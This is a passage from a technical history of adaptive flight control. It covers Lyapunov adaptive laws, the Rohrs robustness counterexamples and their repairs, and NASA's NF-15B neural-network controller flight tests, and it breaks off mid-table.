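The first term can never be positive. The other could have either sign, and the engineer cannot calculate it because k* is unknown. But the adaptive law is the engineer's to choose, and one choice makes the square bracket zero whatever k* may be:

dk/dt = −γ · e · (r − q)

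This leaves dV/dt = −2a · e², so V never increases. The law uses only the command, the measured pitch rate and the model's output.

Because V cannot grow, neither e nor k can grow without limit, and q stays bounded because the model's output does. V falls at a rate of 2a · e² and cannot fall below zero, so the total of e² over all future time must be finite. Because e can change only at a limited rate, it cannot keep returning in ever narrower spikes, so it must go to zero. This last step is Barbalat's lemma.

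Suppose the damage has cut b to 7.4, so that k* is 0.93 while k is still 0.50. The pilot commands a steady 5 degrees per second, and γ is 0.1. Solving the equations numerically gives the following.

| Time (seconds) | Model's pitch rate | Aircraft's pitch rate | Gain k | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 13.4 |
| 0.15 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.54 | 12.2 |
| 0.30 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.57 | 10.2 |
| 0.60 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.59 | 8.7 |
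| Settled | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.59 | 8.5 |

The tracking error has fallen to zero, as the proof guarantees, but the gain has covered only a fifth of the distance to its correct value. It stays at 0.59 because the law changes the gain only when there is an error. When the pilot next moves the stick, the aircraft will again respond slowly. Ten such commands, each made after the response to the last has settled, bring the gain to about 0.83.

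A larger γ would speed this up, and the proof holds for any positive value. But although the proof guarantees where the tracking error ends up, it guarantees almost nothing about how the error gets there, and V can fall steadily while the aircraft behaves badly. Suppose that γ is 10, and that the pilot keeps increasing the command so that the aircraft stays about 2 degrees per second behind it. A small error in the gain then makes both the gain and the pitch rate oscillate nearly three times a second, and the oscillation takes several swings to die out.

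### Why the general proof took until 1980

The derivation requires the elevator to act directly on the rate of change of the measured quantity, so it fails for the MIT-rule example, which has two lags. Copying the Lyapunov law into that example changes the parameter at a rate of −γ · e · c, which for a steady command is the MIT rule again, with the same instability. In general, the path from parameter error to tracking error must be "strictly positive real", which means, among other things, that it never delays a sine wave by a quarter of a cycle or more. A single lag satisfies this condition, but two in a row do not.

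An engineer who could measure every internal quantity of the aircraft could combine the measurements to meet the requirement. If only the input and output were available, the obvious alternative was to differentiate the output, but that amplifies noise. *Stability and Convergence of Adaptive Control Algorithms* (Valavani, 1980) describes how Monopoli avoided this by adding a computed signal to the tracking error and having the adaptive law use the sum, called the "augmented error". Lyapunov's argument then applied to the augmented error but no longer to the aircraft. Engineers could show that the augmented error and the parameters stayed bounded, but they could not rule out that the aircraft's motion and the model's both grew without limit.

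Two Yale papers in the same June 1980 journal issue supplied the missing stability proofs for continuous-time systems. In *Stable adaptive controller design, part II*, Narendra, Lin and Valavani (1980) added a feedback term that keeps the squared speed of adaptation, summed over time, finite, and used this to prove that the aircraft's output stays bounded. Morse (1980), in *Global stability of parameter-adaptive control systems*, proved stability for two other, fairly simple algorithms. Other researchers obtained similar results for controllers that work in discrete time steps, as digital computers do.

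The theorems guarantee that if the pilot's command is bounded, every signal in the loop stays bounded and the tracking error goes to zero, whatever the initial gains and the initial motion. They give no estimate of how large the error may become first or how long it will last, and they do not guarantee that the parameters reach their true values. Valavani reports that in simulations of every algorithm then available, the tracking errors went to zero but the parameters almost never reached their true values.

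The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The engineer knows the sign of the control effect, which here means whether a given elevator movement raises or lowers the nose. If b were negative, V would no longer be a sum of positive terms, and the law would push the gain the wrong way.
- The engineer knows the relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the control input appears. From elevator angle to pitch rate it is one. Counting the actuator's lag makes it two.
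- The engineer knows an upper bound on the order of the plant (the aircraft and everything else in the loop except the controller). The order is the number of first-order equations needed to describe it, and it determines how many parameters the controller must adjust.
- The plant is minimum phase. A common violation is a response that starts in the wrong direction. Altitude behaves this way on an aircraft with a conventional tail, because the tail force that raises the nose first pushes the whole aircraft down. The controller partly works by cancelling the plant's own dynamics, and with such a plant the control movement would grow without limit.
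- The plant is linear, its coefficients are constant, and no disturbance or sensor noise acts on it.

Pitch control can easily meet the first assumption, at least while the aircraft is intact. The last assumption is false in flight, because air is never quite still, gyroscopes are noisy, and actuators have limits, as the X-15 had shown. Valavani says that no global proof existed for systems with noise, and that there were very few rigorous results, if any, for plants whose coefficients change. The theorems therefore covered an aircraft whose behaviour was unknown but constant, although engineers had originally turned to adaptation because an aircraft's behaviour changes. Engineers could hope that slow changes would do little harm, as they did with gain scheduling, but the theorems of 1980 did not prove it.

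### Persistent excitation and the F-8C

The gain in the A-4D example stopped at 0.59 because the aircraft had stopped supplying information. Whether parameters reach their true values depends on a condition called persistent excitation. For a single gain, it requires a window of time T and a positive number α such that

∫ (r − q)² dt ≥ α

over every window of length T, however late in the flight. One command followed by steady flight fails the test, because r − q goes to zero and stays there. A command every few seconds passes it.

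When a controller has several parameters to learn, every combination of them must affect the data. Suppose the controller has one gain on the command and another on the measured pitch rate, as it would need if the aircraft also had natural damping. In a steady pull-up, the command and the pitch rate are equal, so the elevator's position depends only on the difference between the two gains. Gains of 0.9 and 0.5 would give the same flight as 1.4 and 1.0. Steady flying can't distinguish these pairs, however long it lasts, so the pilot has to vary the commands.

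An adaptive controller for NASA's F-8C, a converted Navy fighter with digital fly-by-wire controls, shows the difficulty of estimating an aircraft's characteristics when pilots do not fly to suit the estimation. Stein, Hartmann and Hendrick designed it at Honeywell, the company that had built the MH-96, and described it in *Adaptive control laws for F-8 flight test* (1977). Hartmann and Stein (1981) report in *F-8C Adaptive Control Law Refinement and Software Development* that the company had compared three methods. It chose one that estimates the aircraft's characteristics explicitly and then looks up gains that the engineers had worked out beforehand. The other two were a self-excited limit cycle, the principle of the MH-96, and a Lyapunov-based model tracker.

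Five filters ran in parallel, each based on a different set of assumed aircraft characteristics, chiefly how strongly the tail surface pitched the aircraft. The computer determined which filter best fit the measured pitch rate and acceleration, refined that filter's value for the tail's effect with one correction, and used the result to select the gains. The adaptive part replaced only the airspeed and altitude readings in an ordinary gain schedule. Hartmann and Stein wrote that schedules based on air data could already meet the requirements of an aircraft like the F-8C, so the main benefit of adaptation was to do without those schedules.

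The engineers ran the software on recorded flight data. In one recording of about 135 seconds, the F-8C accelerated from Mach 0.85 to Mach 1.15 while descending from 41,000 to 23,000 feet, and then slowed to Mach 0.80. For roughly the first ten seconds, the estimate of dynamic pressure was badly wrong because the pilot was making no control inputs. After that, the typical error was about 20%. When the engineers used the software to estimate more than two characteristics at once, the additional estimates were hardly more accurate than what they had known beforehand.

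Their design could add a small random test signal to the controls. In simulation, a signal that shook the aircraft by less than 0.05 g kept the error in the estimate of the tail surface's effect to between 10 and 20%. Hartmann and Stein judged the software ready for flight and proposed a sequence of experiments. In the first, someone on the ground would slowly increase the test signal while pilots reported when they could feel it and when it became unacceptable. The estimates would not set the gains in flight until the fourth group of experiments.

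## The Rohrs counterexamples and the repairs they prompted, 1982 to the 1990s

The proofs of 1980 assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree and a bound on its order, and that no disturbance acted on the plant. At a control conference in December 1982, Rohrs, Valavani and two colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented simulations in which those assumptions failed. They concluded in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) that engineers could not rely on any of the adaptive algorithms in the study, because the algorithms were very likely to become unstable.

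Two of the four had contributed to the work they were criticising. Lena Valavani had co-written one of the 1980 proofs, and Gunter Stein had helped design the F-8C's adaptive controller. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs had worked through four classes of continuous-time algorithms and three classes of discrete-time ones.

Errors in the first simulations made it appear that disturbances of a few millionths could destabilise the controller. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic pointed out the mistakes, and in the corrected version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), it took disturbances of 0.1 to 3.0 to destabilise the controller. The instabilities remained after the correction, and Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published them in a journal under the same title.

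### One missing factor

Every aircraft has unmodeled dynamics, because no model can include every lag and every flexing part. Rohrs and colleagues added that models predict phase especially poorly at high frequencies, where the 1980 proofs depend on it.

In their main example, the designer believes that the plant obeys

dy/dt = −y + 2u

where u is the control input and y the output. Control engineers write this as 2/(s + 1), with s standing for differentiation. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), so its output y_m closes in on the command three times as fast as the plant would unaided. The controller is u = k·r − θ·y, where r is the command, k the command gain and θ the feedback gain. Substituting it into the plant equation shows that the response matches the model exactly when θ is 1 and k is 1.5.

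The real plant has an extra factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), such as an actuator might add. It has little effect on slow signals, shrinking a sine wave of 1 radian per second (about one cycle every six seconds) by less than half a percent and delaying it by 7.5 degrees. At 16.1 radians per second, or one cycle every 0.39 seconds, it roughly halves the wave and adds 94 degrees of lag. The rest of the plant adds another 86 degrees, bringing the total lag to 180 degrees, or half a cycle.

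With constant gains, the real loop's stability depends on the equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458θ = 0

The Routh test, which checks stability from the coefficients alone, requires 31 × 259 to exceed 229 + 458θ, so the loop is stable for any positive θ below 17.0. At that limit it oscillates at √259, or about 16.1, radians per second. A fixed controller with θ at 1 has a gain margin of 17, compared with the textbook standard of 2.5 quoted earlier, so it remains stable despite the missing factor.

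The adaptive controller uses the law from the Lyapunov derivation, with one equation for each gain:

dθ/dt = γ · y · e and dk/dt = −γ · r · e

Here e is the measured output minus the model's output. Rohrs and colleagues set γ to 1 and started with θ at 0.65 and k at 1.14, near the ideal values. At the ideal gains, the real plant lags by more than a quarter cycle, the most the stability proof allows, at frequencies above 4.7 radians per second.

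### A command at the wrong frequency

Rohrs and colleagues traced the instability to a sequence of operations that all the algorithms share. The law multiplies the error by a signal, such as r or y, and integrates the product to get a gain. The controller then multiplies that gain by the same signal. Suppose the signal is b + c·sin ωt and the error is a·sin(ωt + φ). Their product has a constant part, ½ac·cos φ, which makes the gain grow with time when integrated. Multiplying the gain by the signal then gives the control input a wave of amplitude ½ac²·cos φ·t. An error of constant amplitude thus produces a control input that grows without limit, and Rohrs and colleagues call such a sequence an infinite-gain operator.

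Infinite gain is not always harmful. Ordinary controllers often use an integrator to remove steady errors, and its output also grows without limit if the error is constant. The integrator has infinite gain only for constant errors, but the adaptive law can have it at any frequency that the error and the signal share. Whether this infinite gain does harm depends on the lag in the rest of the loop.

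At 16.1 radians per second the lag is half a cycle, so the plant moves down when the command goes up. The law responds to the shortfall by raising k, as it would if k were too small, and this makes the plant move further in the wrong direction. When Rohrs and colleagues applied a command of 0.3 + 1.85·sin 16.1t, the system went unstable within a 20-second run, while both gains were still well inside the range that would have been stable if held constant. A slightly larger command at 8 radians per second, where the lag is 133 degrees, did not destabilise it.

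A designer can keep such a command out of the loop by filtering the pilot's input, but disturbances are harder to exclude. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5·sin 16.1t added to the measured output, the same instability developed in just over a minute.

### Parameter drift

A disturbance can destabilize the loop without being at the critical frequency. The simplest case is a command of zero with a constant sensor error. The model's output is then zero, so e equals the measured output y, and the law becomes dθ/dt = γ·y². Because y² is never negative, the feedback gain can only rise, and it keeps rising until the loop is unstable. In a simulation of about a thousand seconds, a sensor error of 3.0 was enough to cause this.

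With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5·sin 8t, the measured output is 2 plus a ripple p, and the error is roughly p. The law for θ multiplies the output by the error, which gives 2p + p². Over a full cycle 2p averages to zero but p² does not, so θ increases. A larger θ alone would pull the output below 2, but the law for k raises k to compensate. Any pair of gains with k = θ + 0.5 keeps the output equal to a constant command, so the two gains increase together while the average output stays within 4% of the command.

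Averaging both laws over each cycle gives a rate of climb equal to half the mean square of the ripple. The table shows θ from its starting value of 0.65 onward.

| Feedback gain θ | Time (seconds) | Ripple in the measured output | Gain margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | ±0.58 | 17 |
| 5 | 38 | ±0.71 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 120 | ±0.36 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 390 | ±0.22 | 1.1 |

After the first minute, the rising feedback gain suppresses the ripple, so tracking improves even as the loop moves closer to instability. An engineer who watched only the tracking error would think the controller was improving. By this calculation, the loop becomes unstable after eight to ten minutes. In the simulation that Rohrs and colleagues published, it was unstable by 560 seconds.

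They also point out that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would therefore take more than half a day to destabilise the loop, so a two-hour test flight would not reveal the instability. Filtering the tracking error did not help because it only lowered the frequency of the destabilising input.

Drift does not require unmodeled dynamics. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs a bounded disturbance for a simple first-order plant. After 5,000 seconds the plant's output has decayed to less than 3% of its initial value, but the feedback gain has reached nearly 190 and is still growing. Unmodeled dynamics make such a gain dangerous because they limit how high the gain can go before the loop becomes unstable.

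### Bursting

Drift doesn't always end in a single, final loss of stability. Sometimes the oscillation corrects the parameter that caused it, and the whole process starts again. Engineers call this bursting. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example with one parameter, in which time advances in steps. The real process is

y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + a + u(t)

and the designer's model leaves out the constant a. The controller uses an estimate θ̂ to cancel the first term and adds the desired output y₀. The estimator comes to rest when the output equals y₀ and θ̂ equals θ₀ + a/y₀. The output is then exactly right and the parameter is wrong.

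With that estimate, each step multiplies any small deviation in the output by −a/y₀. For example, if a is 0.6 and y₀ is 0.5, the factor is −1.2, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 20% every step. As the estimate drifts towards its resting value, the output looks steady until the factor falls below −1, when the output begins to swing. Large swings are informative because a is small compared with them, and they pull the estimate back towards θ₀. The swings then die away, the data become uninformative again, and the drift resumes.

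### Åström's reply

The journal printed the 1985 paper with a commentary by Karl Johan Åström of Lund, who praised Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" but thought infinite gain was an incomplete explanation. He had already argued in *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) that persistent excitation plays a major role. As in the steady pull-up described earlier, a constant command cannot determine both gains, so a disturbance can make them drift along the line k = θ + 0.5 with nothing to correct the drift.

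A sinusoidal command determines both gains, but where they settle depends on its frequency. The gains that make the real plant match the model exactly can be calculated for a single frequency. The required θ is 1.3 at 1 radian per second, 1.7 at 3 and 5.1 at 8. At 16.1 radians per second, it is 17, which is the stability limit, and the required command gain is zero. Slow commands therefore lead the controller to sensible gains, while fast ones lead it towards instability because the plant cannot follow the model at that speed.

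Åström advised monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, either adding a test signal or switching the adaptation off. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data", and noted that several practical adaptive systems already worked this way. On this view, the counterexamples were evidence against careless use of adaptive control. Nguyen makes the related point that a different starting gain or command frequency can stabilise the example.

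Åström's account explains the drift better, because it shows why the gains move in that direction and what would stop them. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Aircraft spend most of their time in steady flight, so a constant command is hardly careless use. And the monitoring he recommended was not part of the algorithms for which researchers had proved stability. Rohrs and colleagues had criticized the algorithms as published, and they acknowledged in 1985 that someone still had to work out how the adaptive systems in actual use differed from them. If those systems were safe, it was partly because they included logic that the stability proofs didn't cover.

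The two sides moved closer. In 1983 Rohrs and colleagues denied that the existing algorithms were serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted the algorithms where the system could switch to a known stable backup controller or had some other "safety net". Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) also wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* together. The Rohrs example became a standard test for new adaptive laws, and engineers later flew a version of it on a small aircraft.

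### Repairing the law

Most of the repairs either limit the gains or add some damping to the law that changes them. The simplest is the dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small:

dθ/dt = γ · y · e if |e| > δ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold δ has to exceed the largest error that disturbances alone can cause, so the designer must know how large the disturbances are. In the example with the 0.5·sin 8t disturbance, the loop amplifies the ripple to 0.55 at the starting gains. To prevent drift, δ would have to exceed a quarter of the command, and the adaptation would ignore any error smaller than δ. If the designer underestimates the disturbance, the drift continues.

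Leakage, also called sigma modification, needs no such bound. Nguyen credits it to a 1984 paper by Ioannou and Kokotovic. It pulls each gain steadily towards zero, or towards some other value that the designer prefers:

dθ/dt = γ · (y · e − σ · θ)

With the constant sensor error of 3.0 and σ at 0.1, θ stops at 2.5, where the leak balances the push from the disturbance. But the leak also acts when there is no disturbance. Under a constant command of 2, it moves the gains along the line k = θ + 0.5 towards the smallest pair that still holds the output up, which is −0.25 for θ and 0.25 for k. With those gains the designer's plant would respond six times more slowly than the model. The real plant would not get that far, because its adaptation loop starts to oscillate once θ falls below about 0.5. The leak that stopped the drift towards one stability limit therefore causes a drift towards another.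 A common refinement turns the leak on only when a gain exceeds a preset size, but this requires the designer to know what size is reasonable.

Narendra and Annaswamy proposed e-modification in 1987 so that the leak would fade as the error did:

dθ/dt = γ · (y · e − μ · |e| · θ)

If the tracking becomes perfect, the gains stay where they are. With the sensor error of 3.0 and μ at 0.2, θ again stops at 2.5. But in real air, a persistent disturbance keeps |e| above zero, so the leak never stops. The leak is also strongest when the error is large, which is when the controller most needs to adapt. The law's behavior is also harder to predict. Nguyen simulated it on an unstable first-order plant and found oscillations whose frequency and size changed when he doubled the command. Sigma modification on the same plant settled at 1.28 for a command of 1 and at 2.18 for a command of 2.

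Projection leaves the law alone until a gain reaches a boundary:

dθ/dt = γ · y · e, or 0 if θ = θ_max and γ · y · e > 0

A similar rule applies at the lower boundary. With θ_max at 5, the example would always keep a gain margin of at least 3.4. The persistent disturbance would still push θ to 5 in under 40 seconds and hold it there, so the controller would become a fixed one with the highest gain the designer allows. The designer's model, 2/(s + 1), is stable for every positive θ, so the designer can't derive the limit of 17 from it. Finding a safe boundary requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out, and a cautious boundary may exclude the gain that a damaged aircraft would need.

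Normalisation addresses a weakness that these laws share with the MIT rule, an adaptation loop that gets stronger with the square of the command. Dividing by the size of the signals removes most of this dependence:

dθ/dt = γ · y · e / (1 + r² + y²)

The controller then learns more slowly from large signals, which are often the most informative. In the drift example, r and y are both about 2, so the divisor is about 9. The gain still climbs to its limit, but takes well over an hour instead of ten minutes.

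The remaining repair changes the inputs instead of the law. For two gains, the condition for persistent excitation given earlier becomes

∫ (a·r + b·y)² dt ≥ α

over every window of length T and for every a and b with a² + b² = 1. A constant command fails this test. If the condition holds, the adaptive system without unmodeled dynamics or disturbances is exponentially stable, meaning that errors shrink by at least a fixed proportion in each interval. Such a system can tolerate some modelling error and some disturbance.

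Rohrs and colleagues warned that the amount it can tolerate may be extremely small. The fast command that destabilised their example meets the usual definition of excitation, so that definition is not enough. The excitation must also have energy at low frequencies, and enough of it to outweigh the disturbance. In an aircraft, this means moving the controls back and forth slowly and noticeably for as long as the controller adapts, whereas the F-8C's designers had hoped to use a test signal that pilots could barely feel.

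Industrial engineers more often took Åström's other option and turned adaptation off when the data were poor. Hägglund and Åström (2000), in *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms*, describe functions in industrial controllers that allow adaptation only when there is proper excitation. They propose others that suspend it when a disturbance begins, when a signal saturates, or when a nonlinearity causes oscillation. The MH-96 had no such protection against saturation. But a supervised controller cannot adapt until excitation returns, so after smooth flight it may enter the next manoeuvre with an outdated gain.

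### What the later theory guarantees

During the 1980s and 1990s, researchers proved new theorems for the repaired laws. A typical theorem assumes that the disturbance is bounded and that the unmodeled dynamics are small enough in a specified mathematical sense. Under those assumptions, all the signals in the loop stay bounded, and the average tracking error is roughly proportional to the disturbance and the modelling error. The 1980 theorems could not guarantee this for any real aircraft. However, the new theorems no longer guarantee that the tracking error goes to zero.

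They are also hard to apply in practice, because the dynamics that must be "small enough" are ones the designer has not modelled. Signals can burst and still be bounded, and the bounds may be far larger than an airframe could survive. Praly (1988) stressed that "bounded" does not mean "stable" or "satisfactory", and showed how a simple adaptive controller with bounded signals can still settle into unacceptable oscillations. He also worked out what a designer must know in advance for a dead zone or persistent excitation to prevent these oscillations.

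Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) used averaging to derive a sharper stability criterion for slow adaptation. Broadly, input energy helps stability at frequencies where the path from parameter error to tracking error lags by less than a quarter of a cycle, and harms it where the lag is greater. In Rohrs's example with the ideal gains, the lag reaches a quarter of a cycle at the 4.7 radians per second found earlier. An engineer can use this criterion to identify safe commands, but only if the gains change much more slowly than the aircraft responds, and after sudden damage to the tail they need to change quickly.

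Nguyen returned to the example at NASA's Ames Research Center with fast adaptation in mind. He shows that the time-delay margin of the standard law shrinks to zero as γ grows, and in one simulation a delay of 0.002 seconds was enough to destabilise it. His own repair, the optimal control modification, makes the leak proportional to the square of the signal:

dθ/dt = γ · (y · e − ν · y² · θ)

The law for k has the same form. As γ grows, the controller approaches u = 2(y_m − y)/ν, which has a constant feedback gain of 2/ν, so engineers can compute its margins by the usual methods. On the plant from that simulation, with ν = 0.2, it tolerated a delay of 0.28 seconds, though the output settled at 1.5 for a command of 1.

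For Rohrs's plant, Nguyen calculates that ν must be at least 0.117, which matches the earlier limit of 17 because 2/0.117 is about 17. He chooses 0.426, which gives a phase margin of 45 degrees and leaves the output about 10% short of a constant command. Sigma modification and e-modification can also stabilise the plant, but he notes that their settings have to be found by trial and error. He avoids trial and error by using the plant's full equation, including the factor that the designer in the example did not know about.

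## Neural networks on NASA's F-15, 1999 to 2010

Damage in flight remained the best argument for adaptive control. In the late 1990s NASA began testing the idea on a full-size fighter, in a project called the Intelligent Flight Control System. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (2006) that pilots had landed some severely damaged aircraft, but these pilots were usually very skilled and very lucky. The project was meant to reduce the skill and luck needed to land such aircraft.

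A controller that relies on diagnosis must identify which surface has failed, and at what angle, before it can respond. NASA wanted one that would respond to the difference between the intended and the actual motion, whatever the cause. Such a controller would also handle mistakes that leave the aircraft intact. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (2008) cites a bomber that crashed in 1984 after its wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, which left it less stable than its controller could handle.

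The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 called the NF-15B. Its two stabilators, the movable halves of the horizontal tail, pitched the aircraft when they moved together and helped to roll it when they moved in opposite directions. A computer moved its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, according to the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The aircraft was unstable in pitch when the canards were held still. NASA could therefore easily imitate damage by having the computers hold one stabilator still, or by having them move the canards wrongly to make the aircraft less stable.

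### What learned in the first generation

The first-generation controller used indirect adaptation. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) lists its four parts. One neural network supplied the aircraft's expected stability and the expected effect of each control surface at the current flight condition. Engineers had trained it on wind-tunnel data, and its weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stayed fixed in flight. An estimation routine calculated the same quantities from the aircraft's measured motion. A second network learned during flight by keeping an organised record of the differences between the two sets of figures. The control law then used the corrected figures to set the gains. The fact sheet calls this design "direct", but *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by the project's chief engineer, Bosworth, calls it indirect, which fits how it worked.

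In 1999 NASA made 15 flights with only the pre-trained network and the control law. Tech Briefs reports that the computer calculated the gains in real time by solving the Riccati equation, a standard way to find gains that balance tracking error against control effort. The gains therefore changed during flight, but only with the flight condition, so this was gain scheduling with a network in place of the stored table.

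The learning network could not have affected the controls on those flights, because NASA had not yet installed the computer meant to run it. The full design connected the network to the controls, and the fact sheet describes plans to test it in 2003 with simulated failures. Accounts of the later flights describe something more limited. AVweb's *"Thinking" Aircraft Passes Test* reports that the system identified and stored the aircraft's characteristics, and SpaceNews describes automatic correction as something the software would do "in its final form". *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, 2009) describes the whole phase as the development and evaluation of an identification method. The network probably learned in flight without moving any control surface, although none of these sources explicitly says so.

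### The second-generation loop

*The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* describes the second generation as direct adaptation, and here the network itself changed the controls.

The pilot's stick movements went first to the reference model. In roll, the model was a first-order lag like the MH-96's:

p_ref = K · (stick position) / (τs + 1)

Here p_ref is the desired roll rate, K is the roll rate per inch of stick, τ is the time constant and s again stands for differentiation. The pitch model was a second-order equation with a frequency and damping that pilots find comfortable.

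The next step, dynamic inversion, turned the desired acceleration into surface movements. The computer held simplified equations for the acceleration that each surface produces, and solved them for the movements needed. With the A-4D figures used earlier, to produce 27.4 degrees per second per second, such a controller would divide by 13.7 and move the elevator 2 degrees. If damage had cut the elevator's effect to 7.4 per degree, the same movement would produce only 14.8.

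Conventional feedback corrected part of the shortfall. It multiplied the tracking error, its integral and its rate of change each by a fixed gain and added the results. Burken and colleagues call this sum U_dd. The neural network supplied a further correction, U_ad.

The network was simpler than its name suggests. A full network of this kind, called sigma-pi, multiplies its inputs together in various combinations before adding them up. The engineers left out the products to keep the number of weights small, so the output was just a weighted sum:

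U_ad = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + … + W₇B₇

In pitch, the seven inputs B were the pitch command, the pitch error, the integral of that error, the roll and yaw commands, a constant and the angle of attack. The weight on the pitch command effectively changed the gain. The weight on the roll command let the controller cancel unwanted pitching during a roll, and the weight on the constant retrimmed the aircraft.

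The computer updated the weights 80 times a second:

dW/dt = −G · (Z · B + L · |Z| · W)

G sets the speed of adaptation, and Z is a learning signal made from the tracking error, much as U_dd is. The term with L is the e-modification leak, which fades as the error does. The minus sign is there because the controller subtracts U_ad from the command, so a negative weight adds gain. According to Burken and colleagues, a Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded.

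The engineers added dead zones and weight limits. To set the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with an intact aircraft, and stopped the learning whenever the error was below 120% of the error seen in those simulations. The weight limits kept the network's authority small for the first flights, but they also restricted how much it could compensate for a failure. A jammed stabilator halves the pitching effect of a command. The weight on the pitch command could go no lower than −0.5, which multiplies the command by 1.5, so this weight alone could restore only three quarters of the intended acceleration.

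### What the simulator showed before flight

The conventional part of the controller caused trouble first. NASA's 2005 lessons-learned entry *Problems Associated With the Use of a Dynamic Inversion Controller* covers combining dynamic inversion with an adaptive network when a control surface has failed. It notes that the engineers had tuned the original feedback gains for the intact aircraft.

Bomben and colleagues attribute the problem to the inversion controller. To produce a clean roll, such a controller calculates in advance how much yaw control to mix with the roll control, using equations for a symmetrical aircraft. With one stabilator stuck, the mixture was wrong and itself pushed the aircraft off course. The network did not remove this error. It could reduce the coupling between the axes only after the engineers replaced the inversion in yaw with a conventional control loop.

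They also had to lower the gains. The first design used very high gains and coped well with simulated failures, but the inversion controller made most of the corrections and the network contributed little. Such high gains also risked exciting vibrations in the structure, as they had on the X-15. With lower gains, the aircraft coped less well with failures and the network had much more to correct.

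Bomben and colleagues admit that the system needed a great deal of tuning, often by trial in the piloted simulator. Engineers can tune only for failures they have thought of, and Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that needing so much tuning contradicts the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures.

### How NASA cleared the experiment

The conventional control laws ran on four redundant channels, which could outvote a faulty one. The network ran on a single research computer, without this protection. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (2009) that using a single computer was simpler but riskier. The worst likely fault was a hardover, a command that drives the controls quickly in one direction and keeps them there.

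The engineers therefore put the protection in the redundant computers. If the aircraft's speed, altitude, angle of attack, rotation or load left the permitted range, the system stopped using the network and returned to the conventional controller. NASA kept the flights between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95, after dropping its original plan to include supersonic flight.

These limits were not enough. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating so fast that the load still peaked at about 10.5 g. The engineers then added what they called a floating limiter, which places a window around the network's command. The command can change at any rate inside the window, but the window moves slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command, stops the learning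 and starts a timer. In pitch, the timer disengages the network after a tenth of a second. With the floating limiter, the load in the simulated hardover peaked at 2.3 g.

The limiter could therefore let through a slow correction for a jammed tail while blocking a fast runaway. But it checked only the size and speed of the command, so a moderate command that slowly made the aircraft harder to fly would also have passed.

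To check the structural loads, the engineers simulated each test manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. If the load in any run exceeded 80% of the design limit load, NASA did not fly the manoeuvre unless further analysis with recorded pilot inputs gave a lower figure. Test engineers also checked the software against written requirements, first in simulation and then with the research computer connected.

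Slow drift in the network's weights was hard to rule out. In simulator tests of the later version of the network, with no failure present, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test. The engineers accepted this because the weights stayed well below one and had little effect when the network disengaged.

In flight, the crew needed up to 14 switch and button actions to engage the network with a failure selected, and the control room cleared and confirmed each selection. The pilots began without failures and worked up to the largest ones. They flew formation farther apart than normal in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

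Larson and colleagues describe the aircraft as "certified for flight test", but this was NASA's approval of its own experiment. The safety case relied on the conventional controller taking over before a wrong command could do harm, not on the network learning correctly. Taking over was easy because the damage was only a software command, so the pilot had an intact aircraft again once the system disengaged. On an aircraft with a real jammed tail, the fallback controller would have to fly the damaged aircraft, perhaps with an airline crew and no control room. Certification for such use would require evidence about the adaptation itself.

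### Flights with a frozen stabilator

In 2006 two test pilots flew the second-generation system at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They compared the aircraft intact, with a failure, and with the same failure and the network switched on. In one task they held formation on an F-18, and in another they kept a gun sight on an F-18 turning at 3 g.

The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. NASA had challenged the team to show that adaptation could improve a failed aircraft's handling by one level. The pilots also rated, from 1 (none) to 6 (worst), the tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging.

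For the frozen-surface tests, the computer locked the left stabilator at its trim position, which is its normal position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that moving the stick fore and aft now produced more roll than pitch (*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, 2007). The table gives the pilots' ratings for precise tracking in formation. Both pilots had rated the intact aircraft 2.

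| Stabilator locked at | Pilot | Handling, network off | Handling, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, falling to 3 |
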